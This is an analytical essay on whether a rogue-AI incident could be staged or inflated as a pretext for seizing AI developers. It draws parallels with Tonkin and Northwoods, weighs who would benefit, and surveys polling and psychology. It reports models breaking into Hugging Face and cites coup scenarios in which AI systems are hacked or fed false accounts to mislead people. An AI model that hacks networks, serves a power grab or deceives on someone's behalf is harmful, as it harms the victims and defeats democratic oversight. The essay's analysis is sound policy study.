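Historians still disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The Naval Institute's article accuses McNamara of distorting the evidence and misleading Congress. The accusation is well supported regarding the raids. On 6 August, Senator Wayne Morse asked him whether the raids might have provoked the North Vietnamese, and McNamara replied that the Navy "was not associated with, was not aware of, any South Vietnamese actions." Three days earlier, he had told Johnson that the raids had played a part in the North Vietnamese attack. McNamara therefore deceived Congress about why the North Vietnamese attacked on 2 August, but this doesn't show that he knew there had been no attack on the 4th.

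The article also states that Hanyok found some of the intercepts to be falsified, but Hanyok wrote that the evidence "was not manufactured" and that NSA staff had taken genuine fragments out of context. For example, one summary cited the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy" as evidence of the attack. The original was an instruction about what a boat should do when it met the enemy, and the Navy had intercepted it hours after the supposed battle.

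In Hanyok's view, NSA personnel made an honest mistake, believed it, and then "deliberately skewed" their reports to support it. He found no written plan and no proof that the White House had pressed them to do so.

The agency's policy director, Louis Giles, disputed this in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the NSA had distributed its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and that the chronology was an internal history. Even the doubt about "comrades" had reached the president, whose experts told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men.

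Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that the experts were wrong, because the Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat" are quite different. Checking the original text would have settled the matter, but that text and San Miguel's full translation are now missing from the NSA's archive. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had written in December 1967 that the original intercepts were in storage. Hanyok concluded that the attempt to make the intelligence fit was "most likely deliberate."

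Hanyok's account of the weeks after 4 August seems to me stronger. Giles is right that the reports went to other agencies, but a busy official who receives a summary containing the word "irrefutably" is unlikely to check it against dozens of reports, and the summaries gave no references that would have helped.

The report of an attack on 4 August was more likely an error than a fabrication. McNamara asked Sharp directly whether the attack had happened, and he held the strikes until he thought he had an answer. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, writes that Johnson and his officials "chose to believe" in the attack, which allows that their belief was both sincere and convenient. The report suited them because they had already drafted a resolution and faced an election in three months.

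On 18 September 1964, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search first. It found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. Officials may have become more careful since August, or they may no longer have needed an incident, but in either case they could wait for evidence when they wanted to.

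An incident can serve as a pretext without being staged. In the Gulf of Tonkin, a few people with exclusive access to an ambiguous signal guessed what it meant, and their superiors treated the guess as fact.

### Operation Northwoods

The intent behind Northwoods is not in doubt, because the planners themselves used the word "pretexts". On 13 March 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the Chiefs' memorandum *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), addressed to McNamara. Edward Lansdale, who ran the government's secret campaign against Fidel Castro, had asked the Chiefs for pretexts that would justify an invasion. They sent him a list, which they described as a preliminary submission for planning.

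Some of the proposed incidents would have been almost entirely staged. Friendly Cubans in uniform would "attack" the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and the Navy might sink a ship near the harbour entrance and hold funerals for "mock-victims." Another plan resembled the loss of the Maine, an American battleship that exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, helping to start a war with Spain. The United States would blow up an unmanned ship near a Cuban city, blame Cuba and send aircraft to stage the rescue of a nonexistent crew. Casualty lists in the newspapers "would cause a helpful wave of national indignation."

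The most elaborate plan was to fake an attack on an airliner. The military would paint an aircraft as an exact copy of a civilian plane belonging to a CIA front company and load it with selected passengers travelling under false names. The real plane, converted into a drone, would meet it south of Florida. The passengers would then land secretly at an Air Force base while the drone flew on over Cuba. There it would broadcast a distress call saying Cuban fighters were attacking it, and a radio signal would blow it up.

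Other proposals would have hurt real people. The Chiefs suggested a fake Cuban terror campaign in Miami and Washington, with attempts on the lives of Cuban refugees that might go as far as wounding them. They also suggested sinking a boatload of refugees, "real or simulated."

The planners wanted international radio stations to pick up the airliner's distress call, so that the United States would not have to "sell" the incident itself. In a similar plan, a fighter pilot would pretend that Cuban jets had shot him down and then land in secret. The other pilots on the flight, who would not know about the plan, would return with "a true story as far as they knew." The Chiefs recommended keeping the paper from regional US commanders, American officers at NATO and the head of the US delegation to the UN's military committee.

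The first item on the list differed from the others because it relied on a real Cuban reaction. The Chiefs thought a "legitimate provocation" would be desirable, so they proposed harassing Cuba and making an invasion look imminent until Cuban forces reacted. A provoked AI incident would similarly involve a real reaction to a secret set-up.

President John F. Kennedy did not take up the proposals. Three days after signing the memorandum, Lemnitzer met with Kennedy, Lansdale and others at the White House to discuss Cuba. According to Lansdale's record, transcribed in *The Lansdale Memo Re* (2021), Kennedy said they were not discussing the use of American military force. That ruled out the invasion the pretexts were meant to justify, but it was not an objection to the deception itself, and a president who wanted an invasion might have answered differently.

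According to Spartacus Educational's *Operation Northwoods*, the Chiefs kept pushing and recommended "a national policy of early military intervention in Cuba". After a meeting in June, Kennedy told Lemnitzer he wanted to send him to Europe to command NATO's forces. The memorandum became widely known only in April 2001, when James Bamford described it in his book *Body of Secrets* and the National Security Archive (2001) posted it online.

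Northwoods is good evidence that senior officials in a democracy can propose, in writing and through normal channels, to fake an attack. It offers little evidence that such plans succeed, because civilian leaders rejected it and no one tested whether the deceptions would have fooled people.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference from Tonkin is who holds the records. In 1964, the NSA collected the messages, translated them and chose which to include in its summaries. A developer that holds the records of an AI incident and faces a takeover has a strong reason to publish anything that contradicts the government, and its engineers do not work for the president. If Congress had been able to call an outside expert with access to the original intercepts, someone might have noticed before the vote that the word "comrades" was missing from the translation.

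This protection works only while the company still has its records and is willing to show them. It may stay quiet, for example, to protect trade secrets, to avoid lawsuits, or because it benefits from the alarm. In the invented data centre example, the officials took the logs along with the chips. They would then hold the evidence and have a decision to defend, much as the NSA did in 1964.

An AI incident is also harder to invent if it has outside victims. The only outsiders with good records of 4 August were the North Vietnamese, whom the US government had little reason to trust. Hospitals would be more credible witnesses, and some of their staff would talk to reporters. Officials could not really invent victims, as Northwoods proposed to do with a ship's crew, unless they kept the victims' names secret.

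Victims are much less helpful when an incident was provoked. A hospital could truthfully confirm that an AI agent had broken into its network without knowing that somebody had told the agent to do it. The pilots in the Northwoods plan would likewise have told a story that was true as far as they knew.

Provoking an AI incident would also take far fewer people. The airliner plan needed two aircraft, painters, pilots, a planeload of passengers and a discreet airfield. Someone with access to a model's instructions and permissions might need only a few colleagues, or none. The Joint Chiefs sent the Northwoods proposals to the Secretary of Defense in answer to Lansdale's request, which left a memorandum, but a smaller operation might leave no comparable record.

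AI developers are also domestic targets when their own government acts against them. An American company can go to court, brief members of Congress and put its engineers on television, none of which was practical for Cuba or North Vietnam. That probably makes a false claim harder to sustain over weeks.

It may not help much in the first few hours. Bombing another country risked a wider war, and Johnson wanted Congress behind him. An order to a company carries no such risk and may not need a vote, depending on which legal powers the government uses. In June 2026, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models. Herrick's doubts reached Washington less than half an hour after Johnson's lunch, but that was too late to change the decision.

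Officials can have an AI model stopped and then spend a few days finding out what happened, an option Johnson lacked. A bombing raid cannot be paused once the aircraft have reached their targets. The urgency over Tonkin came partly from a television deadline, and officials who insist on taking permanent possession of a model that has already stopped running would need a better reason than that.

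## Who would gain from staging or inflating an AI incident

Officials who kept an AI model after the danger had passed would presumably have a use for it, and a head of government could use it in more ways than almost anyone. A rival company or a hostile state could benefit from a false alarm without having access to the model.

### Heads of government

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a crisis could help a leader seize power through AI. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can resign or talk to reporters. AI systems that could do these people's jobs and were trained to obey one leader would remove that check. The argument concerns systems that beat top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. The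 AI of April 2025, when the report came out, was well short of that level.

A leader who asked for a personally loyal AI army would normally meet resistance from legislators, judges and the press. Davidson and colleagues argue that the leader would face less scrutiny in a crisis. If war broke out or threatened, generals might accept badly vetted AI because losing seemed worse. After a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest, a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly, with very little oversight. The loyal systems could easily remain in place after the crisis ended.

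None of this requires a fake crisis, though one of the report's short scenarios includes one. A head of state first puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and uses its systems to win elections. He then has his AI carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A foreign power gets the blame, and he invokes emergency powers. He already controls the AI by then, and the attack lets him extend that control to the rest of the state.

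Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone could deliberately release a rogue AI, which would gather power and then hand it over to that person, but they leave this route out of their analysis. Their main text doesn't describe a leader faking a rogue-AI incident to take over a developer. Their argument is good support for the claim that a leader could exploit an AI emergency, but it takes a further inference to conclude that a leader would stage one.

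A false emergency might be useful even against AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders. Such systems would know less about current events than people do, so someone could feed them a false account of what had happened and might not need to deceive any people.

A head of government could stage or inflate an AI incident fairly easily, because the same person can announce the incident, classify the evidence and sign the order to take control of AI. An elected leader who was found out could lose office and perhaps be prosecuted.

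But a leader may have more reason to play down an incident than to exaggerate it. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, wrote that the first serious harm from unsafe AI would turn the public further against the technology, and against President Trump for his reluctance to regulate it. She also noted that the world economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure. A president who has praised the industry and resisted regulation would draw attention to his own mistake by exaggerating an incident.

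### Security agencies

A security agency could gain money, legal authority and access to models that it would otherwise have to negotiate for. It is also best placed to get a false claim accepted, because it can keep the evidence secret while briefing the people who decide, as the NSA did over the Gulf of Tonkin.

Individual officials may want something different from what their agency wants. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a handful of officers have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the military's AI advisory system and have it tell everyone else that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The false report works because the rest of the military relies on that same system for advice.

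Exposure of a staged or exaggerated incident threatens careers more than institutions, and it can take decades. The NSA released its historian's findings 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and the agency survived the embarrassment. But an agency that protects networks would have to explain why it had failed to stop a rogue AI. If the AI was the agency's own, officials would have an obvious reason to classify the incident.

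### Frontier developers and the charge of regulatory capture

Critics have for years accused AI companies of exaggerating danger. In October 2023 Meta's Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI." Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

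The alleged strategy relies on rules being expensive to follow. A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits, licences and lawyers that a start-up may not be able to afford. Rules can be even harder to follow for developers of *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, because these developers can't supervise or recall the copies.

LeCun cared most about open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his reaction to Anthropic's November 2025 announcement about Chinese hackers. He said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in June 2026, after he had left Meta, he said they were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal".

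Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a new round of these accusations in August 2026. He said the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic had backed exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most capable models. Amodei also said he wanted rules that left room for open models.

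The exemptions reasonably answer the complaint about start-ups. They don't fully answer LeCun's objection, because a large company that publishes the weights of a frontier model would get no exemption. Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation. He accepts that big restaurant chains cope with rules more easily than small ones, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulated markets can stay competitive, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

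Claims of danger can also help sell a product. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts and repeats a seller's inflated claims. Someone who warns that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity is also telling investors that the chatbot is extraordinary. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI companies. In the argument over the Chinese hackers, one security consultant rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack.

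OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar accusation against Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering selected customers Mythos Preview, a model it said had found thousands of serious software flaws. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared the marketing to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. He acknowledged that some safety concerns were real.

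The accusers have interests too. Altman sells a competing product, and Meta was giving away open models when LeCun first complained. More importantly, a warning can be both profitable and true, so knowing who makes money from the claim that Mythos finds thousands of flaws doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Why an actual incident is different for a developer

The best reply to the idea that companies would stage incidents for publicity is that a model that breaks into another company makes its developer look careless, not responsible as a warning about future models would. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made this argument after some people called the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models a marketing stunt. OpenAI had lost control of the models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had taken days to notice, and law enforcement had become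 involved. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubted that the benefit was worth the risk.

The intrusion also delayed OpenAI's work. By August the company had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold, Kahn reports. OpenAI said it also introduced the new controls because an unreleased model, which was not involved in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety rules. Those rules required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

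A government may respond to claims of danger by restricting the company that made them. In June 2026 the United States temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun, a critic of the company, compared the block to banning the printing press. A developer that stoked fear to hurt its rivals could end up restricted itself.

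AI executives seem to expect a political backlash after an AI disaster. The October 2026 stories that AI companies were rehearsing for a catastrophe go back to Curi's report, which Axios published on 9 October. She wrote that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but expected Congress to struggle, partly because so many open models were already in circulation.

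The planning was mostly about educating members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Nothing in Curi's report suggests that anyone planned to cause an incident. The executives in it were mainly worried about becoming the target, and hospitals also rehearse for disasters without wanting them. Still, influence over a hastily written law would be valuable, and someone suspicious of the companies could read this as preparation to profit from a crisis.

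An executive who wants power inside the company may have different incentives. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives could demand exclusive access to the most capable models for reasons such as security or productivity. A frightening internal incident would supply a security reason. The executive could then restrict the model to a few trusted people without disclosing the incident outside the company, which might avoid a lawsuit or shutdown order. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use AI internally, warns that governments' limited visibility into these systems allows this kind of secrecy and speed.

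A company as a whole is more tempted to hide incidents than to stage or inflate them. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, and that the federal government required no transparency from them. A company that stays silent about an incident avoids an investigation and doesn't have to forge logs.

### Competitors

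A competitor gains if a rival has to switch off its best model and loses customers. The competitor could use the rival's product as an ordinary customer, set a trap for the model and report the result, or it could give officials an alarming test result without the context. Officials do listen to such reports. A warning from Amazon preceded the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

Competitors can also gain by describing a true event selectively. Curi mentions a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell the data. An American or Chinese AI company could leave out the hacker and blame the other country's AI.

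After the Hugging Face intrusion, competitors promoted their own products. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, because they restricted cybersecurity work, so it turned to Chinese open models. Within days the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open tools for defence. Platformer judged it mostly a lobbying effort. The alliance stated its purpose publicly, so it was not using the intrusion as a pretext.

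A company caught framing a rival would risk lawsuits and probably its customers' trust. A successful framing could also hurt the company, because a government frightened by one company's model might well restrict everyone's. Developers with similar models therefore have a shared interest in keeping quiet about each other's accidents.

The most violent version of corporate deception is a fictional one in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which a robotics company has launched an unauthorised attack on a foreign country. Fearing arrest, its executives secretly carry out a cyberattack on their own government to distract it and make it more willing to fight that country. The government quickly traces the attack and sends in the military, which leaves the company far worse off than the original offence would have.

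### Foreign states

The players in RAND's crisis game wanted to punish China for a cyberattack but work with it against a rogue AI. A state that had carried out such an attack would therefore benefit from convincing others that a rogue AI was responsible. It could avoid retaliation and might be invited to the emergency talks.

A state that was behind in AI might also stage an incident to make the leading state stop. Sacks argues that regulation would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same limits. If he is right, a false alarm that shut down American developers would be an easy way for China to catch up. Kahn objects that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones, but labelling rules would do little to slow the training of a frontier model.

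Major foreign adversaries might already have the means to stage an AI incident. Davidson and colleagues think these adversaries will probably have some insiders in each other's top AI projects. An insider with access to a model's instructions could provoke an incident that would look genuine in the developer's own logs.

If investigators found the insider, the victim would have grounds for sanctions or worse. The alarm could also spread to the attacker's own AI industry. Platformer reports that American officials were already considering sanctions on Chinese models in the summer of 2026 over alleged copying. A state whose own model escaped would probably hide the escape to avoid looking weak and to keep foreign inspectors out.

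Allies have less to gain, since a shutdown could cut them off. The UK government began assessing that risk partly because of the June restrictions on Anthropic.

### Campaigners

Some people who want strict AI regulation expect to get it only after something goes badly wrong. They use the term *warning shot* for a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after an incident. Legislators would then be responding to an actual failure rather than a forecast.

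*Warning shots* reports that many people have told its author they hope for a warning shot, and calls this grim. It argues that a disaster is unnecessary, because concern about AI has been growing anyway and job losses could also create the political will to act. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls the hope a "fantasy of easy, free support" for AI safety.

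Hoping for an AI accident is very different from causing one, but a campaigner could provoke a small incident as an ordinary customer. Campaigners depend almost entirely on their credibility, so being caught would ruin them, and they would be accused of staging every incident they warned about afterward. They might also be tempted to ignore evidence that weakens a story useful to their cause.

Campaigners against regulation usually gain by playing incidents down or calling them fake. An exposed hoax could also help them, because it would discredit real warnings. They could in principle stage an incident intending it to be exposed, but this would be risky because the public might believe the hoax and miss the correction.

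### When staging would pay

A simple calculation shows how these incentives fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a staged incident gives someone control and *G* the value of that control to them. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the deception in time, *L* the loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of preparing it. Staging pays on average if

*pG* > *qL* + *c*

With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *G* = 100, *L* = 60 and *c* = 5, the expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 60 + 5 = 35, so staging produces a net loss of 5 on average. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the expected loss falls to 17, and staging produces a net gain of 13 on average. Staging breaks even when the chance of exposure is (30 − 5) / 60, or about 42%.

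Good investigators would do better than this, because timely exposure would usually stop the takeover as well as bring punishment. Suppose the scheme never works if someone exposes it and works 37.5% of the time otherwise. At *q* = 0.2, *p* is still 0.3, but the break-even point drops to 33%.

Inflated incidents are probably a more common danger than invented ones, because exaggeration takes almost no preparation and an official caught doing it can blame haste or bad information. Even if *p* is only 0.05, with *L* at 5 and *c* at zero, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss stays below 5 unless exposure is certain.

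Someone who wants a crisis can also wait for a real one. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If there is an even chance of a real incident that would serve equally well, waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, compared with 13 for staging at *q* = 0.2, and there is no forgery to discover. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to find themselves able to. Staging makes more sense for someone in a hurry, such as a leader about to lose an election.

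The formula counts only exposure that comes in time. Exposure after someone has secured control may deter very little, because by then that person may hold the logs and be able to dismiss the investigators. A head of government may also have influence over the prosecutors. Other people may stop resisting once the outcome looks settled, and Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by creating that impression. Exposure could also change nothing if loyal AI systems had replaced the staff who might have refused orders.

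This protection is mostly available to governments. A developer, competitor or campaigner who profited from a fake incident would still face courts and police they did not control, so late exposure could hurt them badly.

Making control temporary would reduce the temptation to stage an incident, even if exposure came late. If an emergency order lapsed after two weeks and *G* fell from 100 to 40, the expected gain would be 12 and the expected loss 17 at *q* = 0.2, so staging would no longer be worthwhile. However, officials who copied the weights during those two weeks would keep much of what they wanted.

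## Why people would believe a claim of rogue AI

A staged incident works only if the right people believe it. On the first night, those people may be a few officials and perhaps a judge. But someone who wants to keep control of AI for months also needs engineers, cloud companies and legislators to cooperate, and they would probably find it harder to object if most of the public was frightened.

### How many people expect AI to get out of control

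Most Americans already say they are worried about AI harming people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

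People can be concerned about a disaster without expecting it. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone who put the chance at 1% could sensibly answer "very", because the outcome would be so terrible.

Polls on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe get very different answers depending on the wording. Android Central reported a late-2025 poll in which 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore," and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and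 don't care*).

The two polls had different samples and questions, and many people may not have a settled view on whether AI will kill everyone, so fear probably didn't halve over the winter. Most voters in the second poll weren't dwelling on that question, since only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

People who firmly believe that AI will escape some day would find an announcement that it had escaped plausible, but they would still need some reason to believe that it had actually happened.

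People may also find human villains more believable. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, found that voters tended to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. So a government looking for a pretext might do better with a story about terrorists with a stolen model, which could justify taking over a data centre just as well.

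Concern about AI extends beyond the United States. In Australia, 64% of people think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). However, the question covers every kind of risk and doesn't mention loss of control.

### Support for stopping AI is not support for seizing it

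Many Americans would accept drastic limits on AI development. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). A year later, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

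Support for stopping AI development looks smaller when people have a milder choice. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. A leader who had just taken over an AI company could cite this figure to present the takeover as what the public had asked for. But the question did not mention seizing anything, and people can want the government to keep AI under human control without wanting officials to own it.

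Other polls suggest people would be wary. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but only 11% wanted the president to regulate it. Of the 2,064 adults CBS News and YouGov interviewed in May 2026, about two-thirds doubted that the government would make sure people used AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

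AI companies would also struggle to reassure the public. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. If a company denied that its model had escaped, much of the public would start out doubting the denial.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If one well-publicised incident could transform public opinion, polls taken after the disclosure should differ from those taken before.

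The best comparison shows that Americans' views of AI barely changed between March and September. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The big increase came before March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

Views on the pace of AI development also look much the same. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults held that view in a survey from 17 to 23 February. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure.

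YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. But much happened in the three years between those polls, and there were other causes even in the last few weeks. Axios reported on 10 September that Anthropic insiders had publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade.

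The intrusion may still have had an effect. Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life, and a break-in at a company most people have never dealt with has little bearing on that. Someone could read about it, conclude that AI escapes are real, and still expect AI to help them in daily life.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions, each of about 1,300 US adults. The second ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI's disclosure. If the centre asked those questions again, it would have a much cleaner comparison of answers before and after the disclosure, though the September warnings would still complicate it.

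### Vivid examples

One dramatic incident might persuade people more than many forecasts. Psychologists' standard explanation is that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *availability heuristic*. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

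An AI that breaks into a company is easier to remember than an expert's probability estimate. The most direct evidence that this matters for AI comes from focus groups run to find out how to persuade Americans to support AI regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and registered their reactions on a dial.

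In the first round, the researchers used a script to argue that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second, they replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Participants reacted much more strongly. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

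The result is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear one version or the other. They also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and the researchers' summary gives no numbers for the size of the effect.

Most participants had not heard of the intrusion before they arrived. If that was true of the whole country, it would help explain why the national polls hardly moved. It also suggests that a government with a television audience could have a much bigger effect than a company's blog post, because it could make sure everyone heard the story, and heard the government's version first.

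### Seeing intentions in machines

People readily attribute motives to moving objects, even when they know the objects aren't alive. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, typically people chasing, fighting or hiding from each other.

People tend to attribute human thoughts and motives to machines. This habit, called *anthropomorphism*, could make a false claim of rogue AI easier to accept. "The model wanted to be free" is a complete story, with a character and a motive, so listeners who hear it may not ask for a more complicated explanation, such as "Someone left a password in a folder and told the model to get the file by any means." A person who had provoked an incident would much prefer that listeners believe the first explanation.

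The idea that anthropomorphism makes people more afraid of AI is an inference from general psychology, and it doesn't always hold. In an experiment published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Those who rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than others trusted a car that drove the same way without those features. Many people who chat with a friendly assistant every day might similarly be slow to believe that it had attacked a hospital.

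Talk of an AI's intentions can also be reasonable. An AI agent that tries one route into a server, fails and tries another is pursuing a goal in a useful sense, whatever it does or doesn't experience. People who insist that machines can't want anything may dismiss a real incident for that reason. One of them told Platformer that "the only intent comes from the prompt". That is too strong as a general rule, because a model can take steps that nobody asked for. It is still useful advice for investigators, since the prompt is where they would find the human intent behind a provoked incident.

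### Film plots

Participants in the second round of Engagious' focus groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and several other films and television programmes. Engagious acknowledges that the script they had just heard mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have reminded them of these titles. Their references therefore don't show that Hollywood had prepared them to believe in rogue AI.

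Research on whether science fiction changes attitudes to machines is mixed:

- Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, in a 2018 paper on "killer robots", found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That relationship is a correlation. People who already dislike the idea of armed robots might choose different films, or remember them better.
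- S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults in a 2016 study and found a correlation in the other direction. The more robots people could recall from films and other media, the less anxious they were about robots. People who recalled robots they felt sorry for also had more positive attitudes.
- Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran a field experiment, published in 2015, in which some people read a short science-fiction story before meeting a human-like robot. They found the robot less eerie than people who had read an information leaflet or nothing at all.

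Only the last of these results supports a causal claim, and in that study fiction made people more comfortable. The studies also measured general attitudes to robots and weapons, and none tested whether someone who has seen *The Terminator* is more likely to believe an official who says that a particular model has escaped from a data centre.

A familiar plot could still help a forger by making the story quicker to tell. Viewers already know what "the AI has escaped" is supposed to mean, so an official could leave out the technical details without seeming to hide anything. But a story that sounds like a film also sounds made up, and the Engagious researchers had trouble getting people past that reaction in their first round.

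### The 1938 broadcast as a caution

People who argue that the public would believe a fake AI emergency are likely to cite *The War of the Worlds*. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, much of it told through fake news bulletins. Newspapers reported the next day that listeners across the country had panicked. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people had heard the play and that at least a million of them had been frightened or disturbed.

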